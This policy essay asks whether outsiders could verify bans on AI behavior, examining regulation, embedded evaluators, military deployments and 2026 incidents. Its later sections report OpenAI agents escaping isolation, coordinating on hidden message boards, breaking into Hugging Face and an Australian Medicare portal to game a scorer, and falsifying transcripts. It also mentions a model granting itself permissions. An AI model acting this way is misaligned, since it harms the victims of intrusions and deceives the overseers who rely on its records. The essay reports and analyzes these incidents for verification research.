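The European rules are the most likely to give foreign regulators evidence about an American system. The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, and signatories report to EU regulators wherever they are based. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering a system that a company puts into service in the EU for its "own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption covers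 using AI to speed up commercial model development. They warn that key boundaries are untested. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

The code requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that regulators would therefore mostly see the general safety framework for systems used only in-house. But they also point to a passage in the Act's preamble that counts a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Their reading leaves open whether this covers in-house use. If it does, companies would seem to owe the detailed reports for those systems too. Even then, the EU would receive the reports for its own enforcement, and governments outside the EU would have no claim to them.

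Lawsuits can reveal more than routine reporting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". They include the intrusion into Hugging Face. Court complaints are normally public, so a foreign ministry can read this one. But a prosecutor sues after something has gone wrong, and Bonta's allegations are not yet proven.

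### What companies publish by choice

Companies decide for themselves which dangers their frameworks cover. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separated "tracked" categories of risk, for which the company had established tests and safeguards, from "research" categories, for which it was still developing tests. Cyberattacks were tracked, but autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards were research categories. The framework's firm commitments therefore did not cover the conduct that advocates most want to ban.

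System cards have since covered such conduct in much more detail. The card for GPT-6 Astra describes a replay of past staff tasks, in one of which Astra granted itself unauthorized permissions. This is unusually direct evidence of how a system might behave inside a company. But OpenAI published the card because it was about to sell Astra. Neither state law requires a public report on a model that a company only uses itself.

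Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports. The commentator thezvi read the 186-page report from August 2026 and wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was impressed by how much Anthropic revealed that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He thought better of the company for it, provided "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A rival state would have no reason to assume that. A company hiding a serious violation could also disclose many smaller problems to look candid.

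Outsiders can at least check whether a published argument holds up. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people answer such surveys inaccurately. These criticisms concern Anthropic's reasoning and don't imply that the company left anything out.

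Some governments test models directly, at the developer's invitation. The American and British institutes first tested a model together before its release in 2024, when they examined a version of Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with both. The American institute, CAISI, had early access to an OpenAI agent and later found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. American companies can evidently show their systems to a foreign government, though Britain is an ally. Much of this testing concerns what products can do and how secure they are, rather than how systems behave in the company's own work.

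### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

Companies sometimes reveal an in-house model by publishing its work. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

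The manuscripts are strong evidence of ability. A rival's mathematicians can check the Lean proofs without trusting OpenAI and, unless they suspect that people wrote the proofs, conclude that OpenAI has a system capable of advanced mathematical work. If governments had banned systems with that ability, the manuscripts would come close to proving a breach.

The proofs reveal almost nothing about how the model behaved. A proof looks the same whether the model found it in one session or started a thousand unapproved sessions to divide up the work. It also does not show whether the model told the staff the truth about its methods. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, but finding one would settle little, because it might be an honest mistake or a gap that the model noticed and hid.

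The manuscripts made the existence of a model public, so outsiders can ask about it, and EU regulators, who can request further documents from companies, would know what to request. But OpenAI chose to publish them. A company that wanted to keep a model secret could use it to write internal code and publish nothing.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Arrangements that give outsiders some of the access employees have challenge the third premise most directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, to judge the risk that agents used in-house would act against their developers' wishes. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

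In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators employee-level access. Later that month executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary and does not commit the companies to tell other governments anything.

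On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The last restriction could matter if a model's architecture affects how readable its reasoning is. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed.

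The first test of these terms came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its broadest conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason for withholding evidence applies especially to a rival state, which has its own AI developers.

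The two METR reports suggest that companies may be more willing to show evidence of misbehavior than evidence of how they make progress. That would make behavior bans easier to verify, because a verifier needs to know what a system did and may not need to know how the company trained it. But two reports are weak evidence, and neither dealt with a breach of international law, which a company and its government would have much stronger reasons to hide.

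OpenAI's program is newer and narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

Apollo's part comes closest to checking a behavior ban. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, including that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use" and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a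 finding is unfavorable.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. This could help a rival, because a public refusal on a particular question gives it a reason to press that question, which it would not have if OpenAI had published nothing.

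The other assessors will reveal less about in-house conduct. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, but cannot publicly share results about internal-only models. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He and three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the program as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

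Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Outside reviewers are also limited by time. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. Evaluators who stay for months will do better but will probably still depend on AI to read the records.

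A rival would also note that both companies chose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and Apollo have better claims to independence and have published findings unwelcome to the companies. But a Chinese official reading their reports would still have to trust researchers whom an American company had let in, and could not send anyone to check their work.

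## What is visible of systems run by intelligence agencies and armed forces

METR can read internal records at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it to. No intelligence agency or armed force is publicly known to have made independent evaluators a similar offer. The third premise, that everyone with direct evidence works for the party whose compliance is in question, could still be false of states if somebody else can observe their systems. The most likely observers are the company that supplied the model, domestic officials who oversee the agency or armed force, and allied governments.

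### Which models run on American classified networks

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified American networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers.

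On 1 May 2026, DefenseScoop reported that eight other companies had agreed to deploy their AI on the department's classified networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover two security tiers, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that the lower tier handles information up to the secret level and that the department's plans for the tools are unclear. The department's announcement describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" but gives no model names or contract terms.

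Most of what outsiders know about particular models comes from officials' remarks. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said users of Maven, the Palantir system the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him naming these products but not the versions.

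Much more information is available about GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. The department added a version of ChatGPT to it in August (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). It says that 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months and deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", but an official told Vincent in September that he couldn't build agents on it. The department and the official may have meant different things by "agent", or the official may have had different permissions from other users. If outsiders can't determine who can build agents on an unclassified platform, they are unlikely to learn much about agents on a classified one.

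Less is public about the intelligence agencies. According to press reports from April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had started using Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI said in March that its services would not go to the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, without a new agreement. Neither side would have to announce such an agreement.

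### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The most detailed public account of what a supplier can see comes from a lawsuit. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk, which lets officials exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic sued, and both sides had to submit evidence. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

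The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for prompts but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. Its usage policy was therefore "a purely contractual limit", in the judge's words. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had no technical means of finding out.

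Anthropic would be equally unable to see breaches of a behavior ban, because the department would keep any log of unapproved copying and any raised risk score.

Michael had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had the access to do so. Its lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. This also matters for verification, because the department runs a model it didn't train and can't fully explain. Before using each new Claude model, the department and cloud companies test it with prompts that mimic real work, without Anthropic's supervision.

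Knowledge of a classified system is therefore split. Anthropic knows how it trained the model and how the model behaved in the company's tests, while the department knows what the model did in service. Detecting whether the model had deceived its military overseers could easily require both kinds of knowledge. An agency might dismiss a false report from the model as an ordinary mistake, while the developer, which would recognize a pattern from training, never sees it.

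Suppliers can also learn how their models are used through personal contact. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor about the use of Claude in a particular operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the model's reliability or the operation itself. Dario Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

The department took offense at the inquiry and at a proposal from December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic offered exceptions to its limits if the department telephoned to ask. His memorandum described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". If the department objects to an American supplier with a top-secret clearance learning about individual operations, it would presumably object more strongly to a foreign inspector doing so.

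### OpenAI's claim that it can check

A supplier can see more of how its model is used if the contract allows it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the military will reach the company's models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that sort activity into permitted and suspicious. Its staff with security clearances will work alongside the government. OpenAI says this design will let it "independently verify" that the department does not cross three red lines, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and automating certain high-stakes decisions.

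If OpenAI is right, Anthropic's lack of visibility resulted from how the two sides arranged that deployment, and another arrangement could give a supplier the evidence a verifier needs. But OpenAI was defending a controversial deal when it made the claim. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. He runs a competitor and had just lost the department's business, so his judgment isn't neutral either.

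The contract language leaves the department considerable discretion. The ban on domestic surveillance covers only intentional use, and the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says, however, that the relevant rules are those in force when it signed, even if the government later loosens them.

All three of OpenAI's red lines ban particular uses of AI, so a classifier built to enforce them might miss an agent that copied itself during permitted work. OpenAI could probably add a check for copying, since it keeps the right to update its classifiers. An agent's lie to a military supervisor would be harder to catch, for the same reasons that OpenAI struggles to catch lies to its own staff.

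Even if OpenAI saw a breach, a rival would not hear about it. The company's stated remedy for a violation is to end the contract. Its cleared engineers work under American secrecy law, so they couldn't legally report a classified incident to Beijing. To a rival, they therefore count as part of the operator's side, as the third premise holds.

The department has not settled how much suppliers should see. On 27 October 2026, Michael ordered an advisory board to study commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, the subjects include ways for vendors to access customer data. This access is meant to help companies build and maintain their services, but it would also let a supplier notice misbehavior.

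### Limits that a supplier builds into a model

A supplier can train its model to refuse certain things, and that training stays with the model on a classified network, where the supplier can't watch it. American courts have made such training legally risky. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. But a month later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one.

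The second law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The appeals judges held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that they also relied on the possibility of updates, although the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery.

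On that reading, a company that trained a model never to start copies of itself could also face a designation if the department wanted a system that did. The risk would be smaller under a treaty, because the government would have accepted the restriction. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and civilian agencies still buy Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

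### Laws that stop at the door

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, excludes military and national security uses under Article 2. The exclusion applies whoever runs the system, including a private contractor working for an army. A product sold to both soldiers and civilians must comply with the Act as a civilian product. EU regulators may therefore hold documents about a commercial model that an army has adapted, but they have no right to ask how the army's version behaves.

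The commercial documents may also be a poor guide to the military version. Claude Gov had fewer usage restrictions than ordinary Claude, and its rules allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A rival that carefully tested the public ChatGPT could still be wrong about how readily the military's version refuses an order.

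States have negotiated one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in 2024. It excludes national defense and doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A treaty on AI behavior with the same exclusions would not cover classified deployment.

American rules have similar gaps. The California and New York disclosure laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, so an agency that only runs one has nothing to report. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires that language models bought by federal agencies be truthful and politically neutral. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

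### Domestic overseers

Inspectors general at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies work outside the chain of command and can look at secret systems. They audit programs, investigate complaints and can see classified records. But the secretary of defense may stop the department's inspector general from pursuing matters involving intelligence or sensitive operational plans, and the inspector general must then inform Congress. The director of national intelligence has a similar power over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, which gives a rival another reason to doubt their independence.

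Inspectors general publish some findings, usually with classified parts removed. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general released an evaluation of Project Maven, the forerunner of the current Maven system. It covered how officials monitored the contracts, not what the software did. An inspector general could investigate unapproved copying, but someone would first have to suspect it.

The law entitles the House and Senate intelligence committees to be "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They hear most of this in closed session and depend largely on what agencies tell them, so they would not hear of a deception that an agency had missed.

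Even where the law requires a report to Congress, legislators may learn little from it. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, he had to notify several committees and determine that no less intrusive measure would do. Judge Lin noted that Hegseth's letters didn't describe any alternatives he had considered. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were complaining in August about the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI while the White House worked with companies on safety measures that it kept secret.

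The department also has internal rules, the best known of which is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The current version dates from 25 January 2023, and OpenAI's 2026 contract cites it. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles. The principle closest to a rule on AI behavior is that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

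The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons. It therefore excludes agents that search foreign software for weaknesses or sort intercepted messages, although such agents could copy themselves or mislead their supervisors. The department doesn't routinely publish its weapon reviews. Congress has required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but it goes to the defense committees.

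The public learns more through lawsuits over public records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept, a news site, obtained through such a lawsuit. These lawsuits can reveal what the military ordered, but agencies may withhold classified records, which would include the logs of a system on a secret network.

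### What Chinese procurement notices show

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, leave a similar gap because they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company or an army that uses a model only for its own work. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which has its own discipline and audit bodies. These bodies don't routinely publish findings about how military software behaves, and no independent court or legislature can force them to.

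Suppliers may know even less than Anthropic did. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies release the weights of their models for anyone to download. A PLA unit can run such a model on its own machines, and the developer may never find out.

The best public evidence comes from the PLA's procurement records. Its units publish many of their tenders and contract awards online, and foreign researchers read them in bulk. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. Autonomous vehicles made up the largest group, and other contracts covered intelligence analysis, equipment maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition. *Harnessed Lightning* estimates that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion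 a year on AI.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul and colleagues at the same center, examines nearly 3,000 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes won the most contracts, but private firms and civilian universities also won many. Neither study is primarily about frontier language models. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding about a dozen PLA tenders from that year naming DeepSeek's models.

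A procurement notice can show which unit wants a product, who will supply it, what the buyer hopes it will do and sometimes its price. This could help verify a use ban or a capability ban. A tender for software that lets a drone choose its own targets would be good evidence of what the PLA intended, though it wouldn't prove that the supplier delivered something that worked. For a behavior ban, the most useful notice would request agents that start other agents without approval. Even that would only show that a buyer wanted the forbidden behavior, not whether any agent did it. Tenders also wouldn't reveal behavior that the operator didn't want, such as an agent copying itself.

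The published notices are also incomplete, because the PLA can keep sensitive purchases out of public view. A lack of notices for a type of system is therefore weak evidence that the PLA doesn't have it.

Chinese scholars work from similar material about the United States. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a commentary on the limits of American military AI, relies on the May announcement for its account of the eight suppliers. American lawsuits and public-records requests also produce court findings and contract terms for which China has no equivalent, so China can learn more from public sources about the United States than the United States can learn about China. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works on national security at OpenAI, urged American negotiators to consider what they could expect from China in return for what they share, according to Broadband Breakfast's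 *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Who can see what

Outsiders can notice more of what an AI agent does when its network is connected to the internet. WIRED alleged in October that a contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon network, and that the agent appeared to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. The contractor's employer, Accenture, said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* explains that the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks have no link to outside networks. An agent there could therefore hardly leave the same kind of trace.

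The table leaves out leaks and espionage. It covers American operators because far less is public about Chinese ones. A rival can learn about the PLA mainly from procurement notices, and the PLA's domestic overseers belong to the Party or the army.

| Who runs the system | Supplier | Domestic overseer | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, in-house | Everything it chooses to log, since it is also the operator | Confidential risk summaries and some incident reports | EU regulators receive safety procedures and serious incident reports; British testers see models that companies offer them | Published safety documents, evaluators' reports and court complaints |
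| Intelligence agency | Possibly nothing after delivery | Inspectors general and intelligence committees can see secret records, within limits | What the agency decides to share | Occasional press reports that the agency uses a model |
| Armed force | Nothing under Anthropic's arrangement; under OpenAI's, what its classifiers and cleared staff detect | Inspector general, defense committees and internal weapon reviewers | What the armed force decides to share, for instance in joint operations | Announcements, procurement notices and contracts released through lawsuits |

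## How unauthorized acts by AI agents came to light in 2026

An AI agent that can reach the internet can do things that outsiders notice, and agents from at least four companies did so in 2026. These cases let us check the fourth premise of the argument against behavior bans. The premise is that an operator can stay silent when its system breaks a rule, and that outsiders can't use whatever leaks out to tell a breach from permitted conduct.

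Most known cases involve agents getting into other organizations' computers, not copying themselves. These cases are still the best available evidence on how outsiders learn that an AI system has done something nobody authorized.

### What Hugging Face saw

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face's security software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, connected several signals and flagged a break-in that had spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face shut the intruder out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but says the company did not know which model powered it. The intruder might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely downloadable model without any. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.

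Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions between 9 and 13 July, in a timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company drew partly on its own records. It also recovered logs that the intruder had left on an outside machine used as a base, after reaching that machine while stopping the attack. A victim that reacts quickly can therefore obtain some of an agent's own records if the agent leaves them outside its operator's network.

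### What OpenAI had already noticed

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI lists earlier signs that the isolation was failing.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not access a file it needed. It left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking someone to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and accessing the internet against the rules.

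On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity brought the store down, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or its importance. The agents had a new message board running on 8 July.

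Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They are also the sort of record a treaty inspector would want. Someone with access to OpenAI's alarms on 27 June would have learned that agents were coordinating without permission, two weeks before those agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders, who had no such access, learned about the boards in August.

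One of the earlier acts did leave evidence on Hugging Face's servers, about seven weeks before the company raised any alarm. On 26 May, agents used credentials they had found online to create a repository there. A new repository made with a valid credential looks much like the ones human users make every day. OpenAI has no evidence that this act was connected to the July intrusion.

### How OpenAI traced the intrusion to itself

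On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. If a foreign government had asked that day whether OpenAI's systems had attacked anyone, OpenAI could have honestly said it knew of no such attack.

OpenAI's security monitor raised an alarm on 19 July because agents were taking control of parts of the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. The company discovered its role in that intrusion because of this separate incident, and might otherwise have taken much longer to do so.

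On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face said its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier, without knowing who was responsible.

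Making the match quickly required evidence from both companies. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI by itself, but it could not have told from the name who was using the server. An outsider could not have ruled out that a hacker had taken over the server and was using it to attack others.

More victims were identified later. The cloud company Modal said on 28 July that the agent had also accessed its systems, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face then clarified that the agents had used a Modal customer's machine and had not compromised Modal itself. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the intrusion, and a few more in other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners, so at least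 some of them probably first learned of this from OpenAI.

### The access METR needed

OpenAI's staff had seen agents using message boards weeks before any outside investigator arrived. METR, the evaluation non-profit, added a count of the agents using the main board and an account of what they were trying to do. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the board was used by roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

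Hugging Face could not have made that count. Its logs covered what happened on its own systems and on the outside base, while most of the agents' conversation took place on OpenAI's internal server. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They needed two large sets of records from OpenAI:

- a copy of the message board, which held about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of longer files;
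- about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought.

For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying the attack but could not show how many agents had used the board for other things. After the investigators said so in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether an agent had interacted with the board.

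They then checked the new set for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A treaty inspector could use the same check on an operator that claimed to have handed over every relevant transcript, but only if the inspector also had a second record, such as the board, that the operator had not trimmed to match.

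The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, excluded its own handling of the incident, and could redact non-public information. It allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of the models' raw reasoning. They report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

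METR's access also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both said in July that the models were trying to steal the test answers. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had mistakenly been given exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Hugging Face's evidence was enough to establish what the agents did on its systems, but only OpenAI had the records that showed why.

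### Records that the agents had altered

Some of those records were false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each exercise, so some worked on ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, show a command other than the one that ran. The investigators found only small and obvious tests of the method, but they cannot rule out having missed subtler cases.

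Of everything the agents did in July, falsifying transcripts comes closest to deceiving overseers. Their reasoning about it concerned the scorer rather than people, so whether it broke a ban would depend on whether a scoring program counts as an overseer. No sign of the falsification reached Hugging Face, but the intrusion was visible from outside, and the investigation that followed happened to uncover the falsified entries.

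There is also some doubt about the copy of the message board. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control of the server to delete or edit messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board. But the possibility matters for inspections in general, because the earlier premises of the argument assume that an operator's records are good evidence and that the difficulty is getting the operator to share them. If agents can change the records, even an honest operator may unknowingly hand over a false log.

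The investigators did much of their analysis with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies but could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not explicitly describe an agent's conduct as malicious and deceptive, though it plainly was. A rival state would be unlikely to accept an investigation in which a suspect's model read the evidence. It could use a different model, but would then have to trust the operator to give that model access to its records.

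In late July, just before this investigation began, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would work, and could take weeks or months. The August investigation covered neither question.

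### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, about three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, another OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending during an internal evaluation and found a way around the site's blocks. It read non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, wrote files to an internal server. Neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that it had reached patient records.

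The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI discovered it in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face case. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and about four weeks after discovering it.

The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency that runs the portal told Australia's cyber defense authorities four days later, but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

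Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that he wanted the inquiry to examine why government systems had failed to detect it. He said three other health-related websites might have been affected. Bot Mutiny counts four systems in all as reached, so the number was less certain than the headlines suggested.

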